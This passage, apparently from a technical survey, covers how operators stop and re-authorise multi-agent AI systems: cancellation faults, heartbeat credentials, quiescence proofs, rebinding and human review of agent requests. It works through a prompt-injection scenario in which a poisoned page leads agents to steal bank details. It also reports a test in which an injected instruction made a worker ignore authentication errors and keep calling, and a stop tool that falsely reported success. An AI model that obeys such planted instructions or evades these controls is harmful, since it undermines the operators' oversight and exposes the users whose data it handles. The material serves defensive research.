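Even ending a single process can be unreliable. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the task controls of three coding agents, with five runs on each. Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex interrupted the right terminal session and stopped the task. Google's Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. The researchers have told the vendors, so newer versions may behave differently.

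*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a similar fault in its authors' own software. In three trials, they interrupted a command that took 30 seconds to run. Each time, the software immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and took effect.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Sajjad Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks for such faults. The test programs contained no language model, because Khan was testing how the frameworks respond to being told to stop. Khan cancelled a run while a tool was working on a separate thread, a part of a program that runs alongside the rest. In all five Python frameworks, the tool's action happened after the caller saw that the run had been cancelled.

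Cancellation did work in the three Python frameworks that Khan tested with interruptible tools. In the JavaScript framework, even these tools finished their actions. Time limits were also unreliable. Three frameworks reported a timeout and then let the action happen, while CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action was complete. OpenAI's framework rejected time limits on tools that it could not interrupt, which seems the best approach because the developer learns of the problem before relying on the limit.

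These tests show that the faults exist but don't measure how often they matter. Khan estimates that a failed cancellation typically lets through one action already under way. That hardly matters for a web search, but it might for a payment.

### Cancellation in agent protocols

The operator often has to ask another program to stop, and the common protocols treat this as a request. The Model Context Protocol (2025), which connects agents to tools and data, has an optional cancellation message that contains the request's identifier and can also give a reason. For slow jobs, the protocol's *Tasks* extension lets a server reply with a reference that the client can use to check progress, and adds a command to cancel the job. Zhu and Wang, whose paper on long-running agents contains the second method described below, point out that acknowledging this command does not prove the underlying work has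 stopped.

The A2A protocol provides for an attempt at cancellation, "but success is not guaranteed", according to a comparison by Zhan and colleagues. It also has no command to cancel all tasks at once, so the operator must list them and cancel each one. In the frameworks they compared, stopping work already under way mostly depended on the cooperation of the program doing it, unless the process was killed outright.

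A protocol could hardly guarantee more. If D's company has already posted a letter, the employer cannot recall it by sending a message. The danger is that the operator sees "cancelled" on a screen and assumes that nothing else will happen.

### How long a token lasts

Suppose F received a one-hour token at 10:07. Unless the service checks with the issuer whether the token has been revoked, F can use it until 11:07.

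Shorter lifetimes help, but agents can do a lot in a short time. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, gives a simple formula for the worst case:

```
calls after revocation = calls per second × token lifetime in seconds
```

With a 60-second token, a person making one request a second could make 60 unauthorised requests, while an agent making 100 a second could make 6,000.

Parakhin therefore proposes limiting credentials by number of uses. An agent might get 50 uses and then have to ask for a new credential, which the issuer would refuse after a revocation. However fast the agent is, it could make at most 50 more calls with that credential. In a simulation of the fast agent, this limit allowed exactly 50 unauthorised calls and the 60-second token 6,000. Sending out a revocation message that took five seconds to arrive allowed 500. (The simulation counts in abstract steps of time,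 treated here as seconds.)

The advantage depends on the agents' speed, though. When Parakhin simulated ten slower agents in a delegation chain three levels deep, credentials limited to 60 uses allowed an average of 32.3 unauthorised calls, slightly more than the 29.9 under a time limit. The limit also applies to each credential separately, so ten helpers with 50 uses each could make 500 calls in total. Even one call can be enough for an attack, as when F stole the bank details with a single web request. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could use the remaining calls for whatever does the most damage.

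Lower limits require more frequent renewals. An agent has to renew its credential for 2% of its operations when the limit is 50 uses, and for 10% when the limit is ten.

### Heartbeat credentials

Deochake's proposal, published in May 2026, leaves the child with a long-lived credential, but services accept it only with a recent signed message from the parent, called a heartbeat. If the operator stops A, the heartbeats stop too, and services soon begin to refuse F without anyone having to get a message through to F or to the services.

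The scheme starts with the keys. Each agent has an identity key pair for signing its own requests, a separate key pair for signing heartbeats, and a secret from which it derives its children's keys. When A creates F, it computes two values:

```
F's private key = Derive(A's derivation secret, F's ID)
F's binding     = Hash(A's public heartbeat key, F's ID)
```

The binding in F's credential ties F only to A's heartbeats. The services F will use store A's public heartbeat key in advance.

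The scheme divides time into numbered intervals, called epochs, of perhaps ten seconds each. In every epoch, A signs a new heartbeat and distributes it to its children:

```
epoch     = time / 10 seconds, rounded down
heartbeat = epoch, Sign(A's private heartbeat key,
                        Hash(A's public heartbeat key, epoch))
```

When F wants to use a service, they go through the following steps:

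1. The service sends F a random number, called a challenge.
2. F signs the challenge together with the latest heartbeat, and returns this proof with its credential.
3. The service compares the heartbeat's epoch with its own clock and refuses if the heartbeat is too old.
4. It checks A's signature on the heartbeat.
5. It recomputes the binding, to confirm that F is really A's child.
6. It checks F's signature, which covers the new challenge, so F or a thief cannot reuse an earlier proof.

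The service needs only its clock and A's stored key for this, so it can refuse F even if it has lost contact with everyone else. Ordinary revocation fails in that situation because the revocation notice can't reach the service.

Deriving F's key from A's secret makes lineage harder to establish, because A can recompute F's private key at any time. F's signature therefore doesn't prove that F, rather than A, made the request. The problem would be worse between companies. If C derived D's key this way, the purchasing manager's employer could sign requests as D, and D's company would be very unlikely to accept that.

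Deochake's model also assumes that each agent has one parent. C would presumably need two credentials, one bound to A's heartbeats and one to B's. Stopping A would then disable only the credential for A's work.

### Where the 40 seconds come from

Deochake recommends a heartbeat every ten seconds and a maximum age, W_max, of 30 seconds. The service measures age in whole epochs, so it accepts a heartbeat up to three epochs old.

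The worst case is that A signs a heartbeat just as an epoch begins, at 10:20:00, and the operator stops A immediately afterwards:

| Time on the service's clock | Age of A's last heartbeat | Can F still use the service? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:20:00 to 10:20:09 | 0 epochs | Yes |
| 10:20:10 to 10:20:19 | 1 epoch | Yes |
| 10:20:20 to 10:20:29 | 2 epochs | Yes |
| 10:20:30 to 10:20:39 | 3 epochs | Yes |
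| From 10:20:40 | 4 epochs | No |

F therefore has 40 seconds, the maximum age plus one interval. If the operator had stopped A at 10:20:09, F would have had only 31 seconds, because A's last heartbeat would still date from the epoch that began at 10:20:00.

If the service's clock is slow, the heartbeat looks younger than it is and F gets extra time. The full bound is:

```
time F can continue ≤ W_max + heartbeat interval + clock error
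                    = 30 s + 10 s + 1 s = 41 s, if the clock is 1 s slow
```

A fast clock instead makes the service refuse F too early. Deochake considers this the more common error, and it is also the safer one.

Deochake reports a 90-fold reduction, from the 3,600 seconds that an unrevoked one-hour token can last to 40 seconds. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the credential's original lifetime. Some systems already use certificates that expire after five minutes, and heartbeats would shorten that period by a factor of only 7.5.

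### What the tests measured

In a test with these settings, the services stopped accepting children after 39.2 seconds, just within the bound. The larger tests used faster settings with a bound of 20 seconds. One had 49 agents on four levels: a root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake stopped the root, the services refused the other 48 agents within 16 seconds.

The 49-agent test matters because the published checking procedure looks only at the immediate parent. If the operator stopped R but A kept running, A could keep signing heartbeats for F. To refuse F, the service must check a heartbeat for every agent above it. Deochake notes that the number of signatures to check grows with depth, so the software evidently checks the whole chain. In a smaller, three-level test, the lowest agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over that test's eight-second bound.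 Deochake counts this as a pass without explaining the excess.

In another test, Deochake counted the tool calls that workers make in the meantime. He stopped the parent of five workers, each running the small language model GPT-4o-mini, while they were making continuous calls. With one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in 44.7 seconds before the measurement ended. With heartbeats, they made 48 more in 11.9 seconds and then none. That is a big improvement, but 48 calls are still plenty for an attacker who knows what to look for.

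Deochake also gave a worker an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep going. The worker followed the instruction and tried ten more calls after its parent's last heartbeat had expired, but the service refused all ten. When the only protection was a filter on the model's text, the worker made 20 successful calls after the shutdown. A strength of having the service refuse calls is that it works even if the model keeps making them.

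Heartbeats add little overhead. They increased the total time for five tasks by 0.71%, from 19.56 to 19.70 seconds, and added about 6.5 milliseconds to each tool call. A faster implementation took 0.26 milliseconds for the whole sequence of signing and checking. Each heartbeat is about 168 bytes, so sending one to each of 1,000 children every ten seconds takes roughly 16 kilobytes a second.

Healthy agents also stop when heartbeats get lost, which is a less visible drawback. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing, services refused 0.15% of legitimate requests when the maximum age was 30 seconds and 1.11% when it was ten seconds. If A loses its connection completely, services lock out all its children within 40 seconds, even though nothing is wrong with them.

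A parent can prepare heartbeats in advance to cover short interruptions. But if A has already handed out three future heartbeats when the operator stops it, F can use those too, which can delay the suspension by up to another 30 seconds unless the services learn of a new key.

### What a heartbeat does not show

A heartbeat proves that A's key is still signing, but not that A is behaving properly. After reading the poisoned page at 10:05, A would have continued to produce valid heartbeats for the next 15 minutes, and F's credential would have worked throughout. Deochake leaves detection to other systems and gives the total exposure as the sum of two delays:

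```
total exposure = time until detection + time until credentials fail
               = 900 s + 40 s = 940 s
```

Reducing the second delay from an hour to 40 seconds is worthwhile, but it would not have prevented the theft at 10:09.

The guarantee also fails if an attacker copies A's private heartbeat key, because they could then sign heartbeats indefinitely, even after the operator had switched A off. The operator would have to make every service reject the key, and the instruction would not reach a service that was out of contact. Deochake therefore assumes that the key sits in protected hardware from which nobody can extract it. If an attacker steals F's key, they can use it only while A's heartbeats continue. In a test of this case, the attacker lost access 13.2 seconds after the parent stopped.

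Suspending one child is harder than the paper suggests. To stop F while E keeps working, A would stop sending F heartbeats. But every child receives the same heartbeat, which doesn't specify a recipient. If E passed its copy to F, or if F found it in one of E's requests, F could combine it with its own credential and pass every check. In one of the paper's distribution methods, agents forward heartbeats to one another. An operator who wants to suspend only F should therefore also block F at the enforcement point.

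Suspending a whole branch by stopping heartbeats is easy to reverse. Deochake suggests giving the credentials themselves a lifetime of about 24 hours, so if the alarm about A turns out to be false, the operator can restart the heartbeats and A's children can continue without new credentials. If the alarm was right, this could be dangerous, because restarting A after cleaning its memory would also reactivate F, with the planted instruction still in its context.

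### Three successful stops and a letter

Even after every service has stopped accepting credentials from A's branch, a job accepted earlier may still run, because the service checked the credential when it accepted the job.

Zhu and Wang illustrate this with a worker that serves two independent sources of authority, which they call roots. To adapt the purchasing example, suppose the manager made two separate grants, one for the price check and one for billing, and C works under both. D's company runs a mail service with a queue and accepts reservations for its next mailing.

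| Time | Event | Report to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 10:18 | For A, C reserves a place in the mailing and queues a request for a letter | None |
| 10:20 | The operator cancels A's task | Cancellation successful |
| 10:21 | The operator revokes A's token | Token revoked |
| 10:22 | A's process ends | Process exited |
| 10:25 | The mail service takes the request from the queue, uses the reservation and sends the letter | None |

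All three reports are true. The cancellation changed the status of A's task, the token no longer works, and A's process is gone. But the message was already in the queue, and the mail service could send it without any further action by A.

B's billing also depends on C, so the operator can't simply remove C. They need to stop the work that relies on the withdrawn grant, wherever it has spread.

### Root-scoped quiescence

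Zhu and Wang's method, published in September 2026, aims for a state they call root-scoped quiescence. A system reaches this state when a withdrawn grant can no longer cause any new protected action and there is a record of everything that services accepted under the grant before they closed it off. "Root-scoped" means that this applies to one grant, so work under other grants can continue.

This makes the method too coarse for the purchasing example. The manager gave R a single task, and both A's and B's authority derives from it, so withdrawing that grant would stop the billing too. Operators who want to stop one branch this way have to give it its own grant beforehand.

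A central ledger stores an epoch number for each grant. An epoch here is a version of the grant, not a ten-second interval. To withdraw the price-check grant, the operator has the ledger retire epoch 1 and move to epoch 2. After that, nobody can use epoch 1 to create a new credential, delegate to another agent or widen an existing permission. In the same step, the ledger fixes a list of the services involved and a list of the messages already sent between them. Moving to epoch 2 does not authorise anything by itself, and the system can never reactivate epoch 1.

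The epoch change does not stop work that is already authorised. The letter could still go out.

**A barrier at each service.** Every service where the old work could have an effect then installs a barrier, a rule to refuse any action based on epoch 1. The service must apply this rule at the last point where it can still refuse. For the letter, that is when the mail service turns the reservation into a mailing. If the mail service installs its barrier at 10:23, it will refuse to mail the letter at 10:25.

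If the service installs the barrier at 10:26, the letter will already have gone. The service must then issue a signed receipt stating that it accepted the letter before the barrier. Each service uses the order of events in its own log to decide what came before the barrier, so nobody has to compare clocks at different companies.

**Messages in transit.** Two services can both truthfully report that they have nothing left to do while a message is travelling between them. C's software might check its outgoing queue just before sending a request, and the mail service might check its incoming queue just before the request arrives. To catch this, Zhu and Wang give each message a unique identifier and require that:

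```
messages sent before the epoch change = messages with a final outcome
```

Each message has three possible outcomes: the recipient accepted it as work it will account for, a barrier refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. The two sides must match message by message, because their totals could be equal even if one message were missing and another duplicated.

**The verdict.** Each service signs a report on its barrier, its remaining work and its messages. A separate program combines the reports and reaches one of three verdicts:

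| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every required report is complete, and nothing can still act under the old epoch | The mail service has refused the letter and has no other work from the price check |
| Not quiescent | The evidence shows that something is still open | The request for the letter is still waiting in the queue |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory | D's company has not replied |

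If the evidence shows a problem, the verdict is "not quiescent" even if other reports are missing. An "indeterminate" verdict does not become "quiescent" through waiting alone. This is sensible because a timeout is not evidence of whether the mail service has stopped.

It also means that the operator may never get a positive answer. If D's company offers no way to check or block its remaining work, the operator has no way to tell from outside whether the letter is still coming, so the only honest verdict is "indeterminate".

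Work that C can justify under the billing grant may continue only after it is explicitly transferred to that grant as part of re-authorisation.

### Seventeen cases and 44 altered traces

Zhu and Wang prove that their method never gives a false verdict of "quiescent" if nine assumptions hold. The hardest to meet is probably that the list of services is complete. If A's script has a route to the internet that nobody listed, the proof does not cover what the script does through that route. The services' barriers and reports must also be reliable.

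They then built a small working version and ran it through 17 cases, all of which produced the outcomes they had specified in advance. The most useful cases compare different ways of stopping the same action. In these cases, a worker process scheduled an action before anyone intervened, acknowledged the cancellation, and then attempted the action anyway.

| What the operator did | Cases | Did the late action succeed? |
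|---|---|---|
| Cancelled only | 2 | Yes, in both |
| Cancelled and changed the epoch | 1 | Yes |
| Cancelled, changed the epoch and installed a barrier | 2 | No |
| The same, with a restart or with a second process holding old data | 2 | No |

Since the action and its timing were the same in the first five cases, the result is good evidence that the barrier caused the difference in outcome. The epoch change alone did not stop anything already scheduled.

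The other ten cases included missing reports, messages in transit and attempts to reuse old permissions. The verdict was "indeterminate" when, for example, a service's behaviour was unknown or a barrier was missing.

The researchers also wrote a separate checking program that shares no code with the first. Its results matched the expected ones in all 17 cases. They then tested it on 44 run records (traces) in which they had changed some detail, such as moving the sending of a message to after the epoch change. They recalculated the hashes each time so that the altered records looked consistent. The checker rejected all 44 because it derived what should have happened from the recorded events.

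Results like 17 out of 17 and 44 out of 44 show that the software follows its own rules in situations its designers anticipated. They aren't success rates, because Zhu and Wang chose both the cases and the alterations, and an attacker may find a situation they didn't consider. The actions were harmless entries in a local program, with no language model. Labels for protocols such as A2A stood for types of service, and Zhu and Wang state that no real service was involved. The checker also cannot detect unrecorded events.

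It is therefore still unclear whether real services could supply the required evidence. Khan's results with a barrier of this general kind are somewhat encouraging. Khan put a separate program, SoundGate, between the agent frameworks and the outside world, and it refused late actions from cancelled runs. It blocked every violation Khan had measured in the six frameworks and added about one millisecond per write. However, it works only if every action passes through it, and it does not track messages between companies.

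### Using the two methods together

Heartbeats limit how long credentials keep working. Zhu and Wang's method is to look for proof that the old authority can't cause anything new, including through jobs that no longer need a credential.

| | Heartbeat credentials | Root-scoped quiescence |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Services refuse the branch's credentials within a known time | Evidence that the old grant can cause no new action at the listed services |
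| Time needed | About 40 seconds with the recommended settings | No fixed limit |
| A service is out of contact | It still refuses old credentials if its clock is right | The verdict is "indeterminate" |
| A service has already accepted a job | The job may continue | The service must refuse it at the barrier or account for it |
| Reversing the decision | Restart the heartbeats | Issue a new grant |

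An operator could use both. Stopping the heartbeats is quick and suits an unconfirmed alarm. Retiring the grant is worth the extra effort once somebody has found the planted instruction, because the operator then needs to know about every queue and scheduled job that A's branch has used. Zhu and Wang would accept a credential's expiry as part of the evidence, provided that the clocks are trustworthy and the expiry also covers anything the agent created with that credential.

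The order of the steps matters if A has planted a program that acts when its signal stops. The missing heartbeat could trigger the program while F's credential still works, which would be for up to 40 more seconds. Blocking the branch at the enforcement point before stopping the heartbeats would close that gap for every action that passes through that point.

Neither method undoes what has already happened. Even with a "quiescent" verdict, a letter may have gone out before the barrier, and a person still has to tell the supplier who received it that the account number was wrong. Parakhin makes the related point that revoking an agent's credential does not remove what the agent has read. F would still have the bank details in its context, and whoever received them at 10:09 would still have them too.

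## Re-authorising the agents that remain

Suppose that by 10:40 the operator has withdrawn A's authority, suspended C, E and F, and stopped sending work to D. The bills are still waiting, so the operator has to decide which agents may act again.

A new credential gives a suspended agent a current source of authority, but the agent also needs a task that the purchasing manager wants done and a context without the attacker's text.

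A is not a safe source of approval for the other agents, and neither is R if A has reported results to it since 10:05. Approval therefore has to come from the manager, or from a rule or task recorded before the compromise.

### Checking again at every action

Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay, a retry or a change of context. An agent returning from suspension may have been through all four. They add that if someone withdraws a permission mid-task, the change has to interrupt the agents already at work.

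Suppose C resumes at 10:45 and picks up a database query that A requested earlier. A system that checked authority only when A delegated to C, at 10:03, would run the query, but one that checks each action would block it because A no longer has any authority to delegate.

The check is less useful if C writes a letter for B and includes a false account number that came from A. B's delegation is valid and C is allowed to request letters, so a permissions check alone would let the letter through. The system would have to compare the account number with a record from before 10:05, or ask the manager.

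Reid and colleagues recommend this but don't provide an implementation. Software that checks permissions on every call already exists, but confirming that the manager wanted this particular letter is much harder.

### Moving C's work to B's authority

C has a second source of authority, so some of its work can continue without A. Zhu and Wang's design for long-running agents lists the combinations of grants that would be enough to authorise each piece of work. It keeps only minimal combinations, in which every grant is needed.

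Suppose again that the manager made separate grants for the price check, which supports A's requests, and for billing, which supports B's. The company's policy determines the combinations:

| Policy for a piece of C's work | Minimal sufficient sets | What remains without the price check |
|---|---|---|
| Either grant is enough | {price check}, {billing} | {billing} |
| Both grants are necessary | {price check, billing} | Nothing, so the work must end |
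| Billing is necessary, with either the price check or the manager's signature | {billing, price check}, {billing, signature} | {billing, signature}, if the manager signs |

A lookup that C started for A uses {price check}, even if {billing} would have been enough. Once the operator withdraws the price-check grant, the lookup can continue only if the system explicitly moves it to another set, which Zhu and Wang call a rebind. A rebind has three conditions:

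```
the new set is one of the job's sufficient sets
the new set does not contain the withdrawn grant
every grant in the new set is current
```

The software then repeats the authorisation decision and changes the record in one indivisible step. It leaves the rest of the job and its limits unchanged, so nobody can use the move to enlarge the job. It also issues a single-use signed receipt. The change does not automatically extend to C's children, so a letter that C has already passed to D needs its own receipt unless the same step covered it.

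Keeping the job unchanged prevents new abuses but preserves any already in it. Suppose A asked C at 10:09 to arrange a letter with a false account number. If the billing grant also covers letters to suppliers, the rebind meets all three conditions, and the letter goes out under valid authority with the attacker's text unchanged.

Giving an agent a new job has the same problem. Even if the operator gave C a new credential under the billing grant, with a fresh key and a short expiry, A's messages would still be in C's context the next time C wrote a letter for B.

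One of Zhu and Wang's 17 test cases was a rebind. They had renewed the alternative grant beforehand, and the software correctly required the new version. In another case, a job that needed two grants presented only one, and the software rejected it. Both cases tested the record-keeping, not the effect of contaminated text.

### Starting a new line of authority

E and F had only A as a parent, so the operator has no other existing grant to move them to, and they would need a new one. Zhu and Wang call this an independent re-root in their October 2026 paper on self-modifying agents.

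The new grant must come from an issuer outside the control of whoever proposes the agent, and a separate certifier must approve the agent. The restarted agent gets a new identity and has no parent in the records. Its permissions must fit within both the new grant and a permanent ceiling for the whole group of agents. The list of revoked ancestors stays in force, so restarting one agent does not reactivate the others.

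Zhu and Wang prove, under their assumptions, that no agent can activate itself using only records it controls. Adding approvers does not help if the same party controls them all, so A could not create a helper to approve F.

An operator might prefer to restore an earlier version, such as A as it was at 10:04. The restored version could regain permissions that the operator has since revoked and budget that the agent has since spent. Zhu and Wang prevent this by separating an agent's contents from its authority. Even if the restored code is byte-for-byte identical, the system gives it a new sequence number and hence a new identity, and it needs fresh approval. Earlier spending still counts against the budget. In one test, an agent had used 90 units of its budget before a successor replaced it. The software let the successor use the remaining ten, then refused any more.

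A could return only through a re-root, though, not through a rollback alone. The version a rollback restores counts as a descendant of the version it replaces, so if the operator has revoked the replaced version, the system rejects the restored one too.

The design has some awkward limits for the purchasing example:

- A re-root requires that no agent in the group is active. If all seven agents formed one group, the operator would have to stop B to restart E, so A's branch would need to be a separate group.
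- Every agent has at most one parent, which rules out C.
- In the prototype, an agent's identity covers eight items, including its code, its choice of model and its policy for handling memory. It does not cover what the memory contains, so an agent could pass every check with the planted instruction still in its notes.
- The prototype relies on a declared list of who controls whom and does not verify signatures. It also does not judge whether a certifier's evidence is any good.

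The software gave the expected answer in all 32 registered cases. A simpler rule that only revoked delegations got 23 right, and the cases it got wrong included a rollback. Zhu and Wang then connected their system to two public self-modifying agents, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and reproduced all 32 decisions with each. However, the 32 cases included only one legitimate re-root and only one attempt to reuse old authority after a rollback.

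### Withdrawing text or starting clean

The revision log that Cai and colleagues propose deals with the text itself. Parent and children share a log to which entries can be added but never removed, and an entry can mark a labelled segment of memory as updated or revoked. Before acting on something in its context, a child checks the log:

```
the item is usable unless the log has an entry
(revoke, the item's segment, t) with t later than the child's creation
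```

F received its copy of A's memory at 10:07. If someone revokes the segment containing the poisoned page at 10:20, F should disregard its copy of that segment from then on, and nobody has to rebuild F's memory. The log also gives investigators a history of what changed.

The parent controls the log, so if A is compromised, it could leave the planted instruction in place and revoke a genuine one, such as the manager's rule against sharing bank details. For re-authorisation, the operator would need to control the log instead.

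Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might not respond properly when it learns that its information is out of date. They suggest a stronger version in which the framework checks before carrying out an action, and rejects or delays any action based on old information. But the framework can do this only if it knows which segments an action depends on. Revoking the original segment would probably miss a summary that A had written for C.

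A clean restart avoids the labelling problem. The operator ends the agent, keeps its records for the investigation, and starts a replacement with standing instructions and a task from a trusted source. Nothing the old agent read carries over into the new one's context, even as a paraphrase. Any useful work is also lost, although a few price lookups are easy to repeat.

A restarted agent is clean only if its inputs are clean. E's replacement would read the project notes, so the operator should first restore a version of the notes from before 10:05. Restarting F with the task that A wrote could repeat the theft.

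The four mechanisms are at very different stages of development:

| Mechanism | What it settles | What can survive it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check at every privileged action | Whether authority is valid now | Harmful content in a permitted action | Recommendation |
| Rebind | Which grant supports the remaining work | The harmful work itself, and the agent's context | Local prototype, one successful rebind among 17 cases |
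| Re-root and rollback controls | Where new authority comes from, and that old authority stays dead | Planted text in memory | Prototype with 32 cases, connected to two public systems |
| Revision log | Which inherited text is no longer valid | Paraphrases and summaries | Specified, with no reported test |

Neither Cai and colleagues nor Zhu and Wang tested whether a language-model agent behaves properly after re-authorisation.

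### How well people review agents' requests

Whichever mechanism the operator uses, some decisions will need a person. The evidence on how well people make them is discouraging.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Two such reviewers whose mistakes were independent would together catch about 25% of dangerous commands.

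Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was arguing for its own product, and the testers may have cared less than they would have about their own projects. The decline over a session suggests fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked through quickly.

A similar pattern appears in real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient in general. However, the agents may have improved, and the study can't separate that from declining attention.

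Letting people set rules in advance does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of these excessive actions. Another group first set standing rules for types of action, but chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions. Assignment was not fully random, because Yan placed the later participants only in this second group. Still, a rule that the manager must approve each of C's actions would leave all the difficult decisions for later.

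Many users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, for instance showing a command but not its effect on the files.

Better information does seem to help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested cases much like the purchasing example. In one, the user told an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. A planted instruction led the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and it then asked for approval to send the file. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, with one of four displays:

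| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact action, including file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, assembled into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from assembling them may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 harmful requests with the assembled display and seven of 30 with the log. Half the requests in the study were harmful, so its volunteers had more reason to stay alert than a manager who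 sees one bad request a month.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should also show whether an action is reversible. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. If the operator refuses one web address, F might try another, so the operator should decide whether to allow the agent and its task as well as single actions.

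People may also give such broader decisions more attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans. Users may reject a plan because they want something different, so this does not prove that they would notice an attack. But it is a reason to ask the manager once about E's new task instead of forty times about its web pages.

Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how many requests each person reviews, handling reversible, low-risk actions automatically, and letting reviewers stop an agent. They would also add known-bad requests to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a similar test, in which the system blocks the faulty action whatever the reviewer decides. If reviewers approve everything, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy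 states.

### Deciding about C, D, E and F

The operator has found the planted instruction and knows that A read it at 10:05, so none of the four agents should resume unchanged. If the alarm about A had been false, all four could have resumed with their existing credentials.

| Agent | Does it still have authority? | What is suspect? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Yes, for B's work | Messages from A since 10:05 | Restart clean for B, and end A's jobs |
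| D | Yes, through C's work for B | The letters requested at 10:10 and 10:11 | Ask a person at each company |
| E | No | The project notes it read at 10:08 | Restart clean under a new grant |
| F | No | Its task, and possibly its inherited context | End |

**F should end** because A wrote F's task after the compromise, and F has no other source of authority. The operator doesn't need to prove that F stole the bank details, because a helper is easy to replace. If the manager still wants prices from the three suppliers, a new helper can fetch them with access to the suppliers' websites but not to the bank details.

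**E can start again with its original task.** A asked E for four suppliers' prices at 10:02, before A read the poisoned page. If the operator logged the request, the manager can approve it once and issue a new grant. E's replacement should look up all the prices again, since the old E read the notes at 10:08 and may have acted on them. If nobody knew when A was compromised, the 10:02 task would be suspect too, and the manager would have to write a new one.

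**C should restart with only B's work.** The billing grant still covers that work, so the software can authorise a new copy of C under it, but the copy must start without C's old context. The operator should cancel A's unfinished jobs instead of moving them to the billing grant, because any of them could contain the attacker's text. If the logs had shown that C received nothing from A after 10:05, C could have resumed B's work without a restart.

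The operator should also check B's requests. If B relied on a false price from the notes or a tainted answer from C, it should restart too, and repeat its requests using the restored notes and the supplier database. If C had permission to change the database, the operator should check the database entries made since 10:05 before B uses it.

D is the hardest case because the operator can neither inspect nor restart it. The employer can cancel the 10:10 letter, which C requested for A, if D has not yet sent it. The 10:11 letter, which C requested for B, is also suspect. The manager should see that letter in full, beside the supplier's account number as it stood before 10:05, and then approve or reject the letter.

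Someone at D's company also has to confirm that D no longer holds the suspect requests in its memory or queue. If the company cannot confirm this, the employer should end the delegation and send B's letters another way.
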